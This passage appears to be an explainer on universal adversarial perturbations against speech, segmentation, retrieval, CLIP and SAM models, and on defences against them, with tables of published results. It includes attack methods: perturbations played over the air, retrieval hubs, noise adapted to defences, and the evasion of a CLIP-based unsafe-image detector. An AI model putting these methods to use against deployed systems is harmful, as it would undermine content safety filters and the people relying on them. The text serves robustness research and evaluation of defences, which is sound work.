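*Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) tested a similar attack by playing the perturbation aloud. Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. The attacker stood 1.7 metres from the microphone and spoke while the universal perturbation played. When the attacker and the impersonated person were the same gender, the attack succeeded every time, a rate 20% higher than the comparison methods achieved.

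This is good evidence that a universal perturbation can survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded over the air by a microphone. But this attack was designed to leave the words intact, whereas an attack on DeepSpeech aims to change them. It increased the word error rate by only 3.55% compared with clean speech, less than Gaussian noise with the same maximum. The test also covered only one distance, and an "accept" or "reject" decision is a much simpler output than a transcript.

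*Imperio* (2019) tested transcription over the air, but with a separate perturbation for each recording. It measured how far the recogniser's output was from the attacker's chosen text at distances of 1 to 6 metres, and found that the error grew with distance. When the attack shaped the noise to be less audible to people, the error rose more slowly beyond about 2 metres. The tests covered several rooms, with and without a direct line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone, and counted an attack as successful only if every word of the chosen text was right. A universal attack has to meet the same conditions with one sound for all speech, so results for individual recordings probably overstate how well it would work.

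### Cameras and printed patches

Metzen and colleagues state that their method doesn't directly allow a physical attack, because the attacker has to control the digital image precisely. Their noise covers every pixel and stays in the same place in each image. To do this with a real camera, an attacker would need to access the connection between the camera and the network or put something on the lens. By 2017, others had fooled face recognition with physical objects, but Metzen and colleagues knew of no practical attack on automated driving or surveillance.

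A printed patch is easier to put into a scene, but Aggarwal and colleagues tested their patch against segmentation on digital Cityscapes photographs, where its size and colours are exactly what the attacker intended. A camera in a moving car would record a printed copy from changing distances and angles, in varying light and with some motion blur.

The random-resizing tests on retrieval systems showed that changes in size alone can weaken a perturbation considerably. A patch meant for the street would need at least the same kind of training at many sizes, as well as colours that a printer can reproduce.

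## What reduces the damage, and at what cost?

The most direct defence is to train a network on attacked inputs. In ordinary adversarial training, the defender computes a separate perturbation for each training image, adds it, and trains the network to still give the right answer. Because the network changes during training, the defender has to compute new perturbations for every batch. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool but usually less accurate on clean images.

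Standard adversarial training also prepares the network for a stronger opponent than a universal attacker, who has to use the same perturbation on every image. In 2019, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, who had all worked on the universal attack on FCN-8s, proposed computing one perturbation for a whole group of training images (*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*).

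### One perturbation for a group of images

If L is the network's loss, the two kinds of attacker can reach these average losses:

per-input: average over x of ( max over δ of L(x + δ) )

universal: max over δ of ( average over x of L(x + δ) )

The per-input value is never lower than the universal value, because a per-input attacker could always use the universal perturbation on every image.

| Perturbation | Loss on image 1 | Loss on image 2 | Average |
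|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| b | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| c | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image uses a on image 1 and b on image 2, for an average loss of 3.0. If the attacker needs one perturbation for both images, the best choice is c, with an average loss of 2.0.

Finding a universal perturbation takes thousands of images, which is too slow to repeat for every batch. Mummadi and colleagues therefore split each batch into groups of s images and compute one perturbation per group, using gradient-sign steps with the gradient averaged over the group. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. Each time s doubles, the worst-case loss falls or stays the same, approaching the worst-case loss for a universal perturbation. Computing time stays about the same because every step still processes each image once.

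A perturbation shared by a group of images can reach a high average loss by fooling only some of them. If perturbation a raised the loss on image 1 to 6, its average of 3.2 would exceed c's, even though image 2 would probably keep its label. To prevent this, Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Pushing the network's confidence in the correct class below 20% then no longer raises the loss.

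### Does a larger group help?

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images, so a higher figure means a more robust network. They computed the attacks on the defended network itself, so the attacker knew its parameters. Budgets below are on a scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

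| Dataset | Ordinary training | Shared training, no accuracy lost | Shared training, some accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, groups of 64 | 14.9 (accuracy 93.3%) | 22.7 | 44.1 (accuracy 90%) |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, groups of 32 | 8.4 (accuracy 77.6%) | 15.0 | 25.6 (accuracy 72.7%) |

Much of this gain comes from adversarial training in general. On CIFAR-10, per-input training withstood perturbation budgets only about 5 lower than training with groups of 64 did at the same clean accuracy. Groups of 8 did no better than per-input training, and groups larger than 64 added little. The results also held against the 2017 DeepFool-based algorithm, so they don't depend on one way of computing the attack.

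A shared perturbation does less harm to each image than one made for that image alone, so the defender can train with a larger perturbation budget for the same loss of clean accuracy. For segmentation, Mummadi and colleagues could use a budget of 30 when five images shared each perturbation, but only 8 when each image had its own.

### Segmentation noise that people can see

The segmentation tests repeated the attack that makes FCN-8s output one fixed Cityscapes scene. Either kind of adversarial training lowered mean IoU on clean images from 49.3% to roughly 45%. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the reduced image size, but the FCN-8s that Metzen and colleagues attacked reached 64.8% at the same size, so this network was probably weaker to begin with.

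The table shows the budget an attacker needed. For the fixed scene, success meant that more than 95% of pixels matched it.

| Training | Universal, fixed scene | Universal, untargeted | Per-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Adversarial, per-input | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Adversarial, shared | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Shared training raised the budget the universal attacks needed to more than five times the original. At a budget of 111.7, each colour value can change by up to 44% of its range. The noise then visibly dominates the photograph and shows patterns of the target scene.

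Training on universal perturbations protects less well against per-input attacks, and Mummadi and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A perturbation made for one photograph can erase existing details, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't be fitted to the edges in each image, so it has to add structure from the target scene. Training on universal perturbations therefore mostly teaches the network to resist added structure.

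Noise below these budgets may still do damage. The original attack matched 91% of pixels at a budget of 10, well before it passed the 95% threshold. Mummadi and colleagues don't report mean IoU under attack, so the defended network might lose a good deal of accuracy at budgets of 10 or 20. They also tested each perturbation on only 16 images.

### Limiting how far an embedding can move

For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues first tried training directly on their ranking attacks, but the training loss diverged, perhaps because the attacks were too strong. They then used a simpler attack that pushes an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position:

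maximise d(x + δ, x), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The defender applies this to every image in the triplet loss and trains the network to still rank the images correctly. All the ranking attacks must move an embedding to raise or lower an image's rank, so one defence can cover them all.

The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing pictures) and Stanford Online Products (120,000 product photographs from eBay). The rank columns show where a stored image ranked after it was attacked, with 0% at the top of the list. The budget is on a scale from 0 to 1.

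| Dataset and budget | Correct first result, clean: before → after defence | Image raised from 50%: undefended / defended | Image lowered from about 2%: undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.1% → 98.3% | 2.1% / 30.7% | 93.9% / 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 88.8% → 79.6% | 1.3% / 32.5% | 100% / 11.2% |
| Online Products, 0.01 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% / 7.5% | 99.7% / 66.4% |
| Online Products, 0.06 | 63.1% → 46.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 100% / 97.3% |

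The defence works well on digits and lowers the clean score only slightly. On real product photographs, it lowers the clean score by more than a quarter and gives little protection against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.06, or about 15/255.

All of these attacks were per-input. Zhou and colleagues appear to have run their universal attacks only on the undefended network. This matters little on MNIST, because a universal attack can't do more average damage than the best per-input attack with the same goal and budget. If their per-input attack was close to the best possible, a universal one should do even less damage. The defence's failure on product photographs is harder to interpret, because a universal perturbation is usually much weaker and the defence might still stop it.

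### Robustly trained CLIP encoders

In 2025, a similar idea worked with much less loss on CLIP. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with an existing method called FARE. Let E₀ be the original encoder and E the one in training. For each image, the defender finds the perturbation that makes

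‖E₀(x) − E(x + δ)‖²

as large as possible, then trains E to make it small. Zhou and colleagues' defence lets the embeddings settle anywhere, while FARE ties them to their original positions. The new encoder therefore still works with CLIP's unchanged text encoder.

Croce and colleagues used it to detect pornographic images by retrieval. The system compares a query with 1,500 labelled images and gives it the label of the nearest one. A per-input attack with a budget of 8/255 pulls an unsafe query towards 16 safe images.

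| Encoder | Unsafe images detected, clean | Unsafe images detected, attacked | Safe images recognised, clean | Safe images recognised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

In this test, the gain in robustness came with almost no loss of performance. On another task, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third, the fine-tuned encoder matched human judgments more often than the original (90.6% against 87.2%). Its accuracy on unperturbed images fell in ordinary image classification, however, so the loss depends on the task.

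These results also use per-input attacks, so they are encouraging for defence against universal noise with the same goal. That reasoning doesn't extend to hubs, because each hub perturbation only has to work on one item. The hub attacks also used a budget of 16/255, four times the 4/255 used in the fine-tuning.

### Correcting for hubs

A search system can also look for items that match too many queries. Zhang and colleagues tested query-bank normalisation, a method designed for hubs that occur naturally. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and records how similar each stored item is to those it matches best. If the first result for a new query also came first for some query in the bank, the system replaces each item's similarity s with

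exp(β · s) / ( exp(β · p₁) + … + exp(β · p_K) )

where p₁ to p_K are the item's similarities to its K closest bank queries and β controls the strength of the correction.

Suppose K is 10 and β is 20. A hub with a similarity of 0.39 to the new query and to each of the ten bank queries gets a score of 0.10. A correct image with a similarity of 0.31 to the new query and 0.20 to each bank query gets a score of 0.90, so it ranks above the hub.

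The table shows how often a hub ranked first on ImageBind, before and after the correction. Here a universal hub targets all queries, while the other hubs target one word or one cluster of similar captions.

| Hub | Intended queries, before | Intended queries, after | All queries, before | All queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
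| One cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |

The defence removes universal hubs from first place and ranks the correct image first for 49.7% of captions, slightly above the 48.4% without an attack or a defence. It hardly affects hubs made for a single topic, because few queries in the bank concern that topic. It may even help an attacker whose hub is made for a cluster, because the hub still appears in the searches it was made for but disappears from nearly all the unrelated ones, where people might have noticed it.

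### What helped SAM2 and SAM3?

Wang and colleagues tested three countermeasures against UCD, their universal attack on SAM3. One, prompt ensembling, uses four prompts for the same object, such as "dog", "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog", and keeps a mask only if its average score is high enough. Another, head fine-tuning, retrains the later layers, including those for the presence score, on clean and attacked images, while leaving the image and text encoders unchanged.

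| Countermeasure | Mask AP, clean | Mask AP, attacked | cgF1, clean | cgF1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 18.7 | 50.3 | 20.5 |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.6 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Head fine-tuning, original noise | 60.6 | 20.8 | 48.9 | 17.2 |
| Head fine-tuning, noise recomputed | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 | 22.7 |

Prompt ensembling worsens all results, including those under attack. Wang and colleagues note that the attack then removes fewer points, but only because scores are already low before the attack. Fine-tuning the head slightly lowers performance on clean images and recovers about two points of AP, but cgF1 under attack falls. One would expect this if the noise mainly damages the image features, since the later layers can't restore information that the frozen encoder has lost.

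For the last row, Wang and colleagues recomputed the noise against the fine-tuned model, and it did less damage than the old noise. An attacker could keep using the old noise, so the recomputed attack was evidently far from the best one available, and its weaker result isn't good news for the defender.

One defense tested on video is a temporal filter, which drops an object if its median score over several frames is too low or its mask changes too abruptly. The table gives mask AP on the clean frames that follow the attacked ones in 15-frame clips.

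| Attacked frames | No filter, clean video | No filter, attacked video | Filter, clean video | Filter, attacked video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 31.4 | 28.9 |
| 7 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| 14 | 53.9 | 43.6 | 38.3 | 37.2 |

In every row, the attacked video scores higher without the filter than with it, so a user would be better off leaving the filter out. The filter does nearly close the gap between clean and attacked video when many frames are attacked.

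*Vanish into Thin Air* reports a similar pattern for SAM2 and the universal attack UAP-SAM2. The study pruned (removed) up to 90% of the model's parameters and, separately, corrupted the images by adding spatter or changing the colour saturation. Stronger pruning or corruption lowered the scores on clean video but left the scores under attack about the same, so neither method restored the masks lost to the attack.

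### Attackers who know about the defence

The tests on SAM2 used noise that was not designed to overcome the defence. Such tests can show that a defence is weak, but a defence that passes them may still fail against noise designed to defeat it. For example, in image retrieval, training the noise under random resizing more than tripled the damage it did to AlexNet. A defender who resized every query but tested only noise trained at a single size would greatly overestimate how well resizing protects the system.

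To adapt, the attacker includes the defence in the loss. If T is a random transformation that the defender applies, the attacker optimises the average over x and T of

L( T(x + δ) )

For some steps, such as rounding during compression, the attacker first needs a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient.

Zhang and colleagues tested compression, blur, colour changes and other transformations of stored images as defences. These lowered the share of clean searches with the right image first by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker computed a hub with the same transformations, it still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, so Zhang and colleagues count the defence as a failure. That seems a little harsh, given that the undefended figure was 85.1%, but the hub still ranked first for more than 6,000 of the 25,000 captions. Zhang and colleagues didn't adapt the hubs to query-bank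 normalisation, so its perfect result against universal hubs could overstate how well it protects against an attacker who does.

An unsafe-image detector built for the LAION image collection, which consists of a small classifier on top of CLIP, also performs worse when the attacker knows more about it. In tests by Croce and colleagues, it detected 28.2% of unsafe images when attackers knew only the CLIP encoder and none when they also knew the classifier.

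### Speech recognisers

A speech recogniser could compress a recording, filter it or add a little noise before transcribing it. Any of these might disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact sample values, but an attacker can apply the same processing while training the perturbation. Noise trained in a similar way, on simulated room echoes, still fooled a speaker recognition system about nine times in ten at new positions in the same room, though the rate may be different for compression or for transcribing speech.

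The system could also try to detect attacks by transcribing each recording twice, once after light filtering, and flagging it if the transcripts differ a lot. An untargeted attack would be fairly easy to catch this way, because filtering would likely change its garbled text. A muting attack on Whisper might go undetected, since both transcripts could be empty and therefore match. A separate voice detector could catch that case by finding speech in a recording with an empty transcript, but it would miss the attack that makes Whisper translate.

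Shared adversarial training should also work for speech, with one noise signal for each group of recordings. The cap on the loss would be especially useful there because the CTC loss has no upper limit.

### Who pays, and when?

The defences put their computing costs in different places. The table also shows how demanding each test was.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Did the attacker adapt? | Extra computation |
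|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adversarial training | universal and per-input | yes | during training |
| Ranking defence | per-input | yes | during training |
| CLIP fine-tuned with FARE | per-input | yes, without seeing the stored images | during fine-tuning |
| Query-bank normalisation | hubs | no | for every new stored item |
| Transforming stored images | hubs | yes | one transformation per image |
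| SAM3, head fine-tuning | universal | yes, but unsuccessfully | during fine-tuning |
| SAM3, prompt ensembling | universal | no | four phrases per search |
| SAM3, temporal filter | universal | no | little |
| SAM2, pruning and corruption | universal | no | little |

On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training takes about five times as much computation as ordinary training, because each batch needs four gradient steps to compute the perturbations before the network can learn from them. It is still much faster than two earlier defences against universal perturbations, which gave less robustness at the same clean accuracy. One pass over the data took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 for a defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and 3,840 for the other. Shared adversarial training does not slow the network down once training is over.

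Query-bank normalisation doesn't change the model, but the system has to compare every new item with the bank, which for a large search engine might hold millions of queries. A variant that uses only part of the bank is over 100 times faster, but universal hubs reach the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full version. Updating the records only occasionally takes even less computation, but each new hub can rank first until the next update.
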